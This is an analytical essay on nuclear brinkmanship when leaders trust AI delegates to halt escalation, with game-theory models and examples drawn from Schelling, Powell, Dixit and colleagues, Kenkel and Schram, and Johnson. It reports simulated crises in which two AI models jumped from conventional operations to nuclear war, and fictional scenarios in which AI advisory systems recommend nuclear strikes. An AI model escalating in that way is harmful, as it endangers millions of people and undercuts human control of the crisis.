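# Brinkmanship when leaders expect their AI delegates to stop short of catastrophe

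## How brinkmanship works and what an AI delegate changes

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that a rival gives way first. In the standard example, two nuclear powers are in a dispute over something that neither would fight a nuclear war to win. Each takes steps that make such a war a little more likely, and the side that can bear less risk backs down. In Cold War crises, national leaders and the officers who carried out their orders took those steps. Leaders could now hand some of them to an AI delegate, an AI system that chooses or carries out moves in a crisis under a leader's instructions. Those instructions might set a stopping point, a level of escalation beyond which the delegate will not go.

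A leader who trusts an AI delegate to stop short of catastrophe may press harder than before, and the leader on the other side may reason the same way. No known crisis has fully tested this arrangement. However, a theory from the first years of the missile age describes how risk becomes bargaining power. It applies here because a delegate that stops in time removes some of the risk on which the bargaining depends.

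### The threat that leaves something to chance

A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can make any war do its adversary more harm than the adversary stood to gain. This should be an overwhelming threat, except that when the adversary's forces can survive too, carrying it out means destroying oneself, and both sides know it. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) asked why two such arsenals do not cancel each other out. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, point to a further difficulty. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so in theory it can be as large as one likes. In practice the rival may defy it, or may comply and see the threatened act happen anyway by mistake. A threatener who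 allows for either possibility wants the smallest threat that will work, but a threat of nuclear war is always a large one.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) offered a way around both problems. Instead of threatening to start a war, a leader can threaten to create a risk of war that the leader does not fully control. The leader can make this threat smaller by lowering the risk. Schelling called it the threat that leaves something to chance, and specified that the chance comes from accidents, false alarms, third parties, panic and the imperfect machinery by which governments decide things. If a leader merely says "I may attack", the decision is still the leader's, and the rival may guess that the leader won't attack. But once the leader has let a situation get somewhat out of hand, the rival can believe the threat, because war could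 happen without anyone choosing it.

Schelling illustrates brinkmanship with a rowing boat. Nobody believes a passenger who says "row, or I'll tip us both over". Rocking the boat is more persuasive than talk, but only if the boat really might capsize. A leader who threatens a risk of war rather than certain war can survive misjudging the rival. If a threat carries a one-in-twenty chance of general war and the rival presses on regardless, there is still a 95% chance that both sides avoid it.

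The best-known image in this literature is of two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump. But Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope, not a sharp edge. The slope gets steeper further down, the ground is uneven, and neither the climbers nor onlookers can tell exactly how likely a slip is. Either climber can endanger both by taking a few more steps down, and the one who can tolerate less risk gives way.

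The threat in the cliff image depends on bad footing. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that Dixit and colleagues reproduce, Schelling removes the loose pebbles and gusts of wind, marks the edge clearly and gives each climber full control of himself. On that cliff, "neither can pose any risk to the other by approaching the brink". In a less familiar version of the argument, from the earlier book, a hitchhiker draws a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the gun goes out of the window. The threat works because high speed carries some risk of a fatal crash but does not make one certain. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker, knowing this, would keep the gun.

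### Chicken, resolve and incidents

Game theorists model the contest as Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst outcome comes if neither does. The table gives the payoffs in Dixit and colleagues' notation, with the leader's payoff before the rival's in each cell.

| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader yields** | 0, 0 | −L, W |
| **Leader stands firm** | W, −L | −C, −C |

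W is the value of winning, L the loss from yielding while the other side stands firm, and C the loss from catastrophe. If both yield, each gets 0. Since W > 0 > −L > −C, yielding alone is worse than both sides yielding, and catastrophe is the worst outcome.

If the game is played only once, catastrophe is certain when both leaders stand firm, so the risk can't rise gradually as it does in brinkmanship. Dixit and colleagues therefore model brinkmanship as a series of steps. If neither side yields at a given step, catastrophe strikes with some probability. If it doesn't strike, the game moves to the next step, where the probability is higher. Neither player can lower the probability except by conceding.

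How far a leader will go down that sequence depends on resolve, which Powell defines as the maximum risk of suffering a nuclear strike that a state will run in order to prevail. In the table's notation, suppose that a leader can yield now and take −L, or hold on at a risk r of catastrophe and otherwise win. Holding on is worth (1 − r)W − rC, which is at least as good as −L if r is no greater than (W + L)/(W + C). Resolve is therefore the highest r that meets this condition. With W and L both at 10 and C at 190, it is 20/200, or 10 per cent. If the loss from yielding doubles to 20, resolve rises to 15 per cent. This calculation is simplified because it assumes the rival will yield if there is no catastrophe, but it matches Powell's argument that resolve rises with the value of winning and the cost of backing down, and falls as the catastrophe gets worse.

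Powell also shows that there is no crisis if both leaders know which of them has the greater resolve. The less resolute one will lose in the end, and so does better to yield at the outset than to run some risk first. Brinkmanship occurs only when each leader is unsure who has more resolve and thinks it likely enough that the other will quit. The leaders need not like danger, and in Powell's account they are very reluctant to go on but even more reluctant to back down.

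The risk of catastrophe at each step of a crisis depends on how likely an incident is and how likely the AI delegates are to halt it. An incident is an event that will lead to catastrophe unless someone or something halts it. In 1962, for example, a Soviet submarine crew off Cuba reportedly mistook flares dropped by aircraft taking photographs for an attack and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo. People halted that incident. Stopping reliability, written s, is the share of incidents that the delegates halt. The chance of catastrophe at a given step is the chance of an incident multiplied by (1 − s). If a step carries a 20 per cent chance of an incident and the delegates halt nine in ten, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. Leaders cannot see s, so they act on believed reliability, the share of incidents they think the delegates will halt, which may differ from s.

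A stopping point does not guarantee a high s, because it governs only what the delegate does, and s also depends on everything else that can go wrong. A delegate can always keep to its limit and still fail to halt an incident started by a false alarm, a local commander or the other side's misreading of a harmless move.

### Delegates that stop and delegates that do not

Strategists have thought about delegation for as long as they have thought about brinkmanship, but mostly about agents who will go further than the leader would, rather than agents expected to stop short. Schelling's examples include thugs hired to collect extortion money, a military commander of known motivation, and allies likely to be more resolute about retaliating. In one of his numerical examples, a player who moves second can expect a payoff of 1. If the player irrevocably hands that move to a third party whose own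 interests lead it to punish defiance, the opponent can no longer hope the player will flinch, and gives in. The player then gets 3, even after paying the third party.

The extreme case is a device built to retaliate without fail, such as the Soviet-era Perimetr system discussed in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023). A delegate built to stop is also automated but has the opposite effect on a rival who understands it. Schelling imagined the ideal instrument of brinkmanship as a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, any spin may set off total war, and the box keeps running until the rival complies, whatever its owner does. A delegate built to stop would step in whenever a spin was about to set off the war.

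Pauly and McDermott (2023) object to Schelling in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, arguing that chance events do not start nuclear wars by themselves. Even when leaders lose control of an incident, they still choose how to respond, and the risk comes from that choice. They may overreact to an accident, lose self-control when humiliated or provoked, or misread the motives behind an act that no leader ordered. If this is right, the delegate matters even more, because much of what a rival fears in a crisis is that the leader will react badly. A delegate that responded to incidents in the leader's place would remove both the danger and the rival's fear of it, but both would return if the leader kept the power to overrule the delegate.

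It is unsettled how much authority governments will give such systems. Johnson described a consensus among nuclear-armed powers, at least for the time being, against automating the retaliatory launch of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes more recent assurances from several nations but doubts that they settle the question for every nuclear power, since military AI may increasingly shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. The argument about brinkmanship applies even if AI delegates have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Schelling counted blockades, radar jamming, troop movements and the sinking of ships among the steps that raise the shared risk, and a delegate in charge of any of these would already be exposing its leader to more of that risk.

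It does not need a disobedient machine either. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who hand their decisions to machines that then deal with one another. They distinguish failures of control, in which a machine does not act on its principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which every machine does so but the result is still bad, as when two self-driving cars both take the fast road and jam it. They show that failures of cooperation can leave the principals arbitrarily far from the best result available to them, even when each has perfect control of a fully capable machine. In their model, however, only the machines act, and they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. That response matters a good deal in a crisis, because each leader decides how hard to press based on what both delegates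 are likely to do.

### Three beliefs

It is easy to run together three different things under the heading of trust in a delegate.

"My delegate will stop in time" is a belief about a system that the leader's own side has built or bought and can test. This belief lowers the leader's estimate of the danger of going further. Johnson gives some reasons to expect leaders' confidence in their delegates to be high. People tend to defer to machines, presuming that their outputs rest on hard science or on calculations beyond human capacity, and leaders are prone to overrate their control of events. Johnson acknowledges that the argument is mostly deductive because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation. The behaviour of AI systems in simulated crises gives some reason for caution. In the exercises reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every model treated the nuclear threshold as different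 in kind from other thresholds, yet under deadline pressure two of them proved capable of jumping straight from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war.

A leader who believes that the rival's delegate will stop in time is judging a system they have not tested, and the rival has good reason to misdescribe it. A different bias is at work here, since leaders tend, as Johnson notes, to see adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. Believing that the rival's delegate will stop also lowers the leader's estimate of the danger, but it weakens the rival's threats as well, because a leader who is sure of it has little reason to fear the delegate's next move.

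Another belief, that the rival is still afraid, is about a person. The leader gets W only if the rival yields, and the rival yields only if the danger they perceive exceeds their resolve.

A leader can consistently hold all three beliefs only if the rival sees the danger differently or can bear much less of it. Suppose the step carries a 20 per cent chance of an incident and both leaders have a resolve of 5 per cent. A leader who thinks the delegates are 95 per cent reliable sees a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and stays, while a rival who thinks they are 50 per cent reliable sees a 10 per cent risk and gives way. If the rival comes to share the leader's opinion of the delegates, the rival also sees a 1 per cent risk and is no longer under pressure to give way.

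If an AI delegate were sure to stop, and both sides knew it, going nearer the brink would gain nothing. Schelling argued that two climbers with firm footing and a clearly marked edge have no hold over each other, and such a delegate would supply both. But a leader who trusts the delegate has also lost the main reason for keeping back, and may go nearer anyway, either hoping that the rival trusts the delegate less or simply because the steps now seem to carry little risk, which is a mistake if s is actually somewhat below 1.

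Powell reached a related conclusion about missile defence. He argued that unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because a protected country would press its interests harder. This holds even for a government that knows exactly how good its defences are. An AI delegate that halts incidents resembles a missile shield in its effect on the leader, but not in its effect on the rival. A shield protects only its owner, so the adversary has as much to fear as before, and Powell expected a state facing one to be more likely to back down. The delegate also protects the rival, so a leader who presses harder because of it may face a rival who is no longer afraid.

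## Formal models of one leader who trusts the delegate to stop

A leader's trust in a delegate changes how both the leader and the rival behave. The effect on the leader is simpler to work out, because it requires only the payoffs from Chicken and an assumption that the rival will give way unless catastrophe comes first. This assumption is strong, and a model with two active sides, like that of Dixit and colleagues, doesn't need it. But making the assumption isolates one step in the argument, from "my delegate will stop in time" to "I can press harder".

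### The limit of acceptable risk

Suppose the leader's payoffs are 1 for winning (W), −1 for yielding (−L) and −10 for catastrophe (−C). The leader's resolve, (W + L)/(W + C), is 2/11, or 18.2 per cent. Let r be the chance that a crisis produces an incident. Without a delegate or anyone else to halt it, every incident becomes a catastrophe, so the leader stands firm as long as r is below 18.2 per cent.

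A delegate that halts a share s of incidents cuts the risk of catastrophe from r to r(1 − s). The leader acts on the share they believe it will halt, b, and so stands firm while r(1 − b) is below 18.2 per cent. The leader's resolve is unchanged, but a crisis must become more dangerous before it reaches that limit.

| Believed reliability | True reliability | Highest chance of an incident the leader accepts | Risk of catastrophe at that point |
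|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate | No delegate | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 30% | 45.5% | 31.8% |
| Above 81.8% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

A leader who correctly believes that the delegate halts 60 per cent of incidents will enter crises two and a half times as likely to produce an incident. At that limit the risk of catastrophe is again 18.2 per cent, so the added danger cancels the delegate's whole safety benefit. If the leader believes the figure is 60 per cent but it is only 30, the leader enters the same crises and runs a risk of 31.8 per cent, well above what the leader meant to accept.

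As long as there is some level of incident risk the leader would refuse, the true risk at the limit equals resolve multiplied by the ratio of the delegate's true failure rate to the believed one, (1 − s)/(1 − b). The same overestimate of reliability, in percentage points, therefore raises the risk more when the delegate is more reliable. A leader who puts reliability at 20 per cent when it is 10 ends up with a risk of 20.5 per cent, while a leader with the same resolve who puts it at 80 per cent when it is 70 ends up with 27.3 per cent.

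These figures are the limits of what the leader will risk, and many crises never reach them. If a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of an incident, the leader stands firm with or without the delegate, so a delegate that halts 60 per cent of incidents cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4. If the chance is 30 per cent, the leader would yield without the delegate and run no risk, but stands firm with it and runs a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe.

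The delegate's overall effect on the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on the mix of crises. It lowers the risk when nearly all crises are mild. But if the chance of an incident is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent, the average chance of catastrophe per crisis is 1.7 per cent without a delegate and 4.1 per cent with one that halts 60 per cent of incidents. This is true even though the leader knows exactly what share of incidents the delegate halts. The increase comes entirely from crises in which the leader would otherwise have backed down.

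### A delegate reliable enough to cap the risk

Once the leader believes the delegate is more than 81.8 per cent reliable, no incident risk is a deterrent. Even if an incident is certain, the leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is under 18.2 per cent and stands firm. This would be the worst outcome if the belief were badly wrong. But if the delegate really halts 90 per cent of incidents, the risk of catastrophe cannot exceed 10 per cent however hard the leader presses, well below the 18.2 per cent the same leader would have accepted with no delegate.

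This is the best argument for delegates. It doesn't depend on the leader being careful or well informed, since a leader who wrongly believes the delegate is infallible still runs a risk of at most 10 per cent. With crises spread evenly as before, the leader's average payoff also rises from −0.82 to 0.45, mostly because the leader no longer has to yield.

However, the cap applies to each crisis, and the leader now stands firm in all of them. With the same even spread, the average chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, about three times what it was without the delegate. The delegate would have to halt about 97 per cent of incidents to bring it below the original 1.7 per cent. Powell similarly found that missile defence raised the danger unless it was extremely effective. A leader may reasonably accept this trade-off, but the payoffs count only the harm that catastrophe does to the leader. Most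 of the harm from a nuclear war falls on other people, who gain little or nothing from the leader's extra victories.

The argument also assumes at most one incident per crisis. If a crisis produces two, and the delegate has an independent 90 per cent chance of halting each, the risk of catastrophe is 19 per cent, which is above the leader's original limit. With five incidents, the risk is 41 per cent. And the model holds s constant however hard the leader presses, although incidents in a more intense crisis may come faster and be harder to halt. If reliability fell to 75 per cent when an incident was certain, the risk would be 25 per cent.

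The results also depend heavily on the assumed loss from catastrophe. Ten times the value of winning is very low for nuclear war. If the loss is 1,000 times that value, the leader's resolve falls to 0.2 per cent. The delegate would then have to halt more than 99.8 per cent of incidents for its reliability alone to keep the risk below what the leader would have accepted without it. If the delegate halted 90 per cent and the leader knew this, the leader would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of an incident instead of 0.2 per cent, and the maximum risk of catastrophe would be unchanged. The case for delegates is therefore strongest in disputes where the worst outcome is bad but not ruinous, and requires near-perfect reliability where the worst outcome is nuclear war.

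### Resolve in the published models

The published models of brinkmanship mostly cover how leaders with different levels of resolve behave, rather than what happens when a leader acquires a way to halt incidents. They are still relevant because a trusted delegate affects the leader's choices in much the same way as extra resolve does.

Political scientists long used "resolve" loosely. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, credits Powell's early models with justifying a definition of resolve as a ratio of payoff differences that helps determine who prevails. The formula (W + L)/(W + C) is such a ratio. Its numerator is what the leader gains by winning instead of yielding, and its denominator is what the leader loses if the contest ends in catastrophe instead of victory.

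In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) proved that more resolved actors take greater risks and do better on average in a contest of nerves. They define this as a crisis in which each side's moves raise or lower the chance of a nuclear exchange, and in which resolve matters only through a side's willingness to face that exchange. The result holds whatever the order of moves, and whether the players bluff or tell the truth. Kenkel and Schram place Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) in this class. Nalebuff models the conflict as a war of attrition in continuous time, in which both sides keep incurring losses until one quits and the other wins.

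In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a challenger moves against territory worth 1 to the defender, who can respond in two ways short of war. The mild response recovers 0.4 of the territory's value and carries a 5 per cent risk of war. The strong response recovers 0.75 and carries a 20 per cent risk. A resolute defender values war at −1 and a less resolute one at −2. For the less resolute defender, the expected value is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.28 for the mild response and 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.20 for the strong one, so it chooses the mild response. For the resolute defender, the values are 0.33 and 0.40, so it chooses the strong one.

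If the less resolute defender has a delegate that halts 60 per cent of the incidents that would lead to war, the risks fall to 2 per cent for the mild response and 8 per cent for the strong one, and the payoffs become about 0.35 and 0.53. The defender therefore switches to the strong response, and the risk of war rises from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. The defender will switch if it believes the delegate halts more than about 19 per cent of these incidents, but the risk falls below the original 5 per cent only if the delegate actually halts more than 75 per cent. If the actual rate is between these two figures and the defender estimates it correctly, the delegate makes war more likely.

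The pattern does not always hold when resolve also affects what the limited measures cost, which Kenkel and Schram call a contest of capabilities. In their second example, the mild measure costs the more resolute defender 0.1 and the strong measure costs 0.4. For the less resolute defender, the costs are 0.45 and 0.5. The more resolute defender now picks the mild measure, with its 5 per cent risk, because it costs 0.3 less than the strong one. The less resolute defender picks the strong measure and runs the 20 per cent risk.

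An AI delegate could make a leader either less or more likely to use dangerous measures. It might carry out patrols, jamming or a blockade at so little direct cost that the leader prefers them to something more dangerous. But Kenkel and Schram find that when stronger measures add little to the risk of escalation, states choose among measures mainly on direct cost. A delegate that halts most incidents keeps that added risk small. If it also lowers the direct cost of the stronger measures, the leader has little reason to avoid them.

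Kenkel and Schram's larger complaint is that much of what nuclear powers do to each other isn't a contest of nerves. Western governments have armed Ukraine, despite some risk of a wider war, because the arms were useful in themselves, not because they hoped the risk would frighten Russia into retreat. In pure brinkmanship, trusting a delegate is self-defeating because a leader who wins by frightening the rival loses that advantage if the rival also trusts the delegate. But when leaders can win by taking ground, they keep it even if the rival is calm, and so have a more lasting reason to press harder.

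### Military power and risk

Standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, argued that this was largely an assumption and that it fits badly with crises in which leaders had to trade off power against risk. Sending more forces makes a state more likely to get its way in the fighting, but also makes the fighting more likely to escalate out of control.

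In Powell's model, a challenger brings less military power to bear when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If each increase in force adds a great deal of risk, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at lower levels becomes more likely. A leader who trusts a delegate to halt incidents expects each extra division or squadron to add less risk, so Powell's result suggests there would be fewer small clashes and more large ones. The simple model with one leader can't show this because its leader chooses only whether to stand firm, not how much force to use.

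A stopping point is one way for a leader to manage the trade-off. *Threading the Needle*, an article on how nuclear powers use conventional force against each other, argues that such force can coerce a nuclear rival only if the attacker meets two conditions. First, it needs an operation that can succeed within limits on its location, targets, force and duration. Second, it needs nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, so that the rival is deterred from escalating to avoid defeat.

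A leader could write such limits into a delegate's instructions and, if they trusted the delegate to keep to them, would see more operations as usable. According to the article, though, opportunities should be rare because limits often make it harder for an operation to succeed. The target can also adopt a nuclear posture that makes even a small operation dangerous. The delegate may then stay within every limit its leader set and still cross the lower threshold at which the target's forces react.

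### The length of a war

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions the idea that more force always means more nuclear risk. In Schram's model, the risk comes from how long two nuclear powers fight, because a longer war creates more chances for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the other side's command system. Extra force can shorten a war by making it lopsided, or lengthen it by making the sides more equal.

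The model treats a war as a race between two processes, a nuclear exchange that arrives at rate n and a conventional victory that arrives at rate a/(x(1 − x)). Here x is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and a sets how quickly wars end without going nuclear. Whichever process arrives first ends the war, so the chance that it turns nuclear is

n / (n + a/(x(1 − x))).

Since x(1 − x) is largest when the sides are equal, even contests last longest and are the most dangerous. With a and n both at 1, an even war has a 20 per cent chance of turning nuclear, compared with 8.3 per cent for a war the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

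A leader who trusts the delegate to stop assumes a lower value of n. Suppose n is really 1, but the leader believes it is 0.2 because the delegate is supposed to halt four out of five incidents. For an even war, the leader then estimates the risk at 4.8 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. If the delegate actually halts two in five, n is 0.6 and the real risk is 13 per cent. Delegation could also raise n, since Schram lists automated launch decisions among the factors that increase it.

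Schram's most surprising finding is that nuclear risk can make states either more restrained or more aggressive. A state that fears a long war may hold back, or it may strike hard to finish quickly. Schram argues that the second response explains the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 and Indian action in Kashmir in 2019, and that Powell's model, which generally predicts restraint, cannot account for them.

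A leader who trusts the delegate to stop has less reason to fear a long war, and so less reason to open with an overwhelming blow. The leader may fight more mildly and for longer, which complicates the simple story that a leader who sees less risk always presses harder. If the trust is misplaced, the danger comes from the extra time spent at war.

Schram's conditions for deterrence show that trust can work in opposite directions. Suppose each side values a territory at 6, a nuclear exchange costs each side 9, fighting costs each side 1 per unit of time, and a is 1. The challenger stays out if the defender's chance of winning is at least 6/(1 + 9n). When n is 1, a defender with a 60 per cent chance of winning just deters an attack. A challenger who trusts a delegate to halt one incident in five puts n at 0.8, which raises the threshold to 73 per cent, so the challenger attacks that defender.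 If the delegate in fact halts nothing, the war has a 19 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If the challenger expects the delegate to halt four incidents in five, no level of defence is enough to deter an attack.

The effect reverses when neither side cares much about the territory. If it is worth only 1 to each, deterrence is most likely to fail because the defender is unwilling to fight. With n at 1, the defender needs a 90 per cent chance of winning to fight. A defender who trusts a delegate and puts n at 0.2 needs only a 64 per cent chance. If the challenger knows this, it stays out, so the defender's misplaced trust helps keep the peace.

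Both examples are greatly simplified. In Schram's model, only the defender can build up forces, and everyone knows everything, including n, so a leader who is wrong about n is an addition to the model. The model also leaves out crises like the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a conventional war. Schram leaves to later work the question of whether rapid decisions themselves make escalation more likely. This is a serious gap for AI delegates, because they would probably act faster than the officers they replaced. A delegate could shorten a war and still make it more dangerous if more incidents occurred per hour.

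### The stability–instability paradox

In 1961, Glenn Snyder set out the idea that safety at one level of conflict may encourage risk-taking at another, which became known as the stability–instability paradox. When two states can each destroy the other whatever happens, neither wants an all-out nuclear war. If each is confident that the other doesn't want one either, they may think it fairly safe to fight below that level. The think tank BASIC cites the military stand-off between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as an example of the dangers. It says nuclear weapons have made full-scale war between the two less likely, but doctrines for fighting below the nuclear threshold put the region at serious risk.

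Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two explanations of the paradox. The "red-line" explanation is that leaders fight at low levels because they think the nuclear stalemate will keep the fighting from escalating. The "brinkmanship" explanation is that low-level fighting always carries some risk of nuclear war, and leaders accept or use that risk to win concessions. Johnson thinks the red-line explanation is dominant and that the confidence behind it is misplaced.

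A leader who trusts a delegate to stop has the same kind of confidence as a leader on the red-line reading, but places it in a machine instead of the rival's fear of destruction. In the simple model, this leader sets believed reliability close to 100 per cent, so almost no level of incident risk is a reason to hold back.

Johnson argues that AI in nuclear command systems will not make crises safer, using a comparison from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis wrote that better brakes would not make the game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to be as intimidating as before. The leader in the table who correctly trusts a 60 per cent reliable delegate also faces as much risk at the limit as before, but this leader goes further because the danger seems to have shrunk, not to intimidate the opponent.

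The comparison assumes that the drivers can always go faster. If the cars had a top speed, good enough brakes would make the game safer. Similarly, a delegate that halts 90 per cent of incidents makes a crisis safer if the crisis can produce only one. The delegate's effect on safety therefore depends largely on whether a crisis can keep producing new incidents. Johnson expects AI to make that problem worse by leaving less time to deliberate and adding to the confusion of fast operations on several fronts.

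Johnson develops this view in two fictional wars over Taiwan, set in 2030. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 06:30. American and Chinese advisory systems then treat each other's precautions as preparations for attack. The Chinese system recommends a limited conventional strike at 07:45, and military leaders approve it five minutes later. At 07:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and millions die in the exchange that follows. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and humans authorise each major move.

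Johnson offers the scenarios to test assumptions rather than to predict a war. They can't show how likely such a war is, because Johnson chose what happens. The two systems in the first story also have no stopping point, since their job is to advise, and they recommend going further. The story does suggest how a delegate might become less reliable just when the leader needed it to be reliable. If one side's precaution counts as an incident for the other, two fast systems can produce incidents faster than either can halt them.

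The second story comes closer to describing a delegate with limits. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber strikes the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. The bomber's AI co-pilot keeps to a list of approved targets, but the list includes this base, whose loss China sees as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. China hits American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning. Each side means its moves to be proportionate and to encourage the other to stop, but neither understands the other's limits well enough to see this.

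## Formal models of two leaders who make the same assumption

The calculations for a single leader assumed that the rival would give way unless catastrophe came first. A rival who also trusts the delegates to stop short of catastrophe may not. A model of that case has to let both leaders choose, each without knowing how much the other fears catastrophe.

### Chicken over thirteen days

Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis with one step for each day from 16 to 28 October 1962. A leader's payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for yielding while the rival stands firm, and both leaders know this. The payoff for catastrophe is −C. Each leader knows their own C, but knows only that the rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A leader whose C is below 1 prefers catastrophe to yielding, so one leader in ten will never yield.

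If neither leader yields, the daily probability of catastrophe starts at 1 per cent and reaches 100 per cent on the final Sunday, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect. Dixit and colleagues call these figures informed guesses. They set the middle of the range to match President Kennedy's estimates of 20 per cent or more.

Leaders with a high C yield early, and those with a lower C yield later as the danger rises. Each day therefore has a threshold, the value of C at which a leader is indifferent between yielding now and holding on for one more day. On Saturday 27 October the threshold is about 1.42. A leader with that cost sees a 21 per cent chance that the rival will yield that day, in which case holding on gains 1. If the rival holds on too, yielding costs 1, while holding on costs 1.27 on average. The 1.27 combines a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing 1.42 with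 the probable cost of yielding on Sunday instead. The leader is indifferent because the 21 per cent chance of gaining 1 balances the 79 per cent chance of losing an extra 0.27.

| October 1962 | Chance of catastrophe if neither yields | Leaders hold on if C is below | Chance of catastrophe that day, if the crisis lasts that long | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1% | 1% |
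| Monday 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 7% | 19% |
| Wednesday 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 13% | 30% |
| Friday 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 30% | 46% |
| Saturday 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 46% | 53% |
| Sunday 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 71% | 58% |

The risk is thus near 50 per cent on the last Saturday and near 60 per cent over the whole crisis. Setting the highest possible C anywhere between 5 and 20 made little difference to the results.

This model has no AI delegates, but they can be added by supposing that both leaders believe delegates would halt 80 per cent of the incidents behind these figures. The leaders would then treat Friday's 50 per cent as 10 per cent, the figure for the previous Monday, when leaders with a C as high as 4.3 were still holding on. They would treat Saturday's 75 per cent as 15 per cent. For the leader with a C of 1.42, the average loss from holding on through Saturday would be about 0.93 even if the rival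 held on too. Yielding means a loss of 1, so this leader would hold on even with no hope that the rival was about to yield.

Dixit and colleagues infer that both sides in 1962 must have been very hard-line to hold out as long as they did. They add that both may instead have underestimated the daily risk until they saw from the near-collisions of the last two days how much control they had lost. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that American superiority left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, no choice but to back down.

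A rival would also struggle to tell the two explanations apart, because a leader who doesn't much mind catastrophe and a leader who thinks the delegates will prevent it both refuse to back down. The difference is that a near-collision could change the second leader's mind. Delegates might make that less likely, since a leader who hears that they have just halted an incident could take it as proof that they work.

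### One confrontation with delegates on both sides

A smaller game isolates the effect of trust. It amounts to the last day of the thirteen-day game with delegates added. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. W and L are both 1, and each leader's C is again spread evenly from 0 to 10. The leaders choose once, at the same time. If both stand firm, an incident is certain, and the delegates together halt it with probability s. If they halt it, both leaders get 0.

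Let f be the chance that the rival stands firm. Yielding is then worth −f. Standing firm is worth (1 − f) − f(1 − s)C, because the leader wins if the rival yields and otherwise faces whatever danger the delegates leave. Standing firm is the better choice when (1 − s)C is no more than 1/f. If both leaders use the same threshold c, then f is c/10, and the condition becomes

c² = 10/(1 − s).

The table shows what happens when both leaders know the true value of s. The last column averages over all possible values of a leader's C.

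| Reliability of the delegates, s | Leaders stand firm if C is below | Both stand firm | Catastrophe | Average payoff to each leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 10% | 10% | −0.16 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 20% | 10% | −0.22 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 50% | 10% | −0.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 100% | 10% | −0.50 |
| 99% | No limit | 100% | 1% | −0.05 |

Better delegates do not change the chance of catastrophe until they halt more than 90 per cent of incidents. Delegates that halt half of all incidents, for example, also double the share of confrontations in which both leaders stand firm, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent. It would also be 10 per cent if the leaders settled on unequal thresholds, with one usually standing firm and the other usually yielding, because the product of the thresholds would be the same.

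Powell reports a similar result from Nalebuff's model of a gradual crisis. In that model, states drop out sooner when danger rises faster, so the risk they run does not depend on how quickly the crisis becomes dangerous. Time matters to them only because risk grows with it. The same reasoning suggests that states would stay in longer if delegates made danger rise more slowly.

Delegates can increase the average loss even when catastrophe is no more frequent and no one has misjudged anything. Without delegates, only leaders with a C below 3.2 stand firm, so a catastrophe falls on two leaders who mind it relatively little. With delegates that halt 90 per cent of incidents, leaders with a C of 9 or 10 also stand firm, and the average loss is about three times as large.

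### Misplaced trust on one side and on both

Suppose the delegates actually halt half of all incidents, but the leaders believe the share is different. The chance of catastrophe then depends on what each leader believes about the delegates and on what each thinks the rival believes.

| What the leaders believe | Who stands firm | Both stand firm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trusts the delegates at all | Each leader, if C is below 3.2 | 10% | 5% |
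| One believes 80%; the other believes 0% and knows that the first trusts them | The trusting leader always; the doubter if C is below 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Both believe 80% and know this of each other | Each leader, if C is below 7.1 | 50% | 25% |
| Both believe 80%, and each thinks the rival believes 0% and will yield | Both, always | 100% | 50% |

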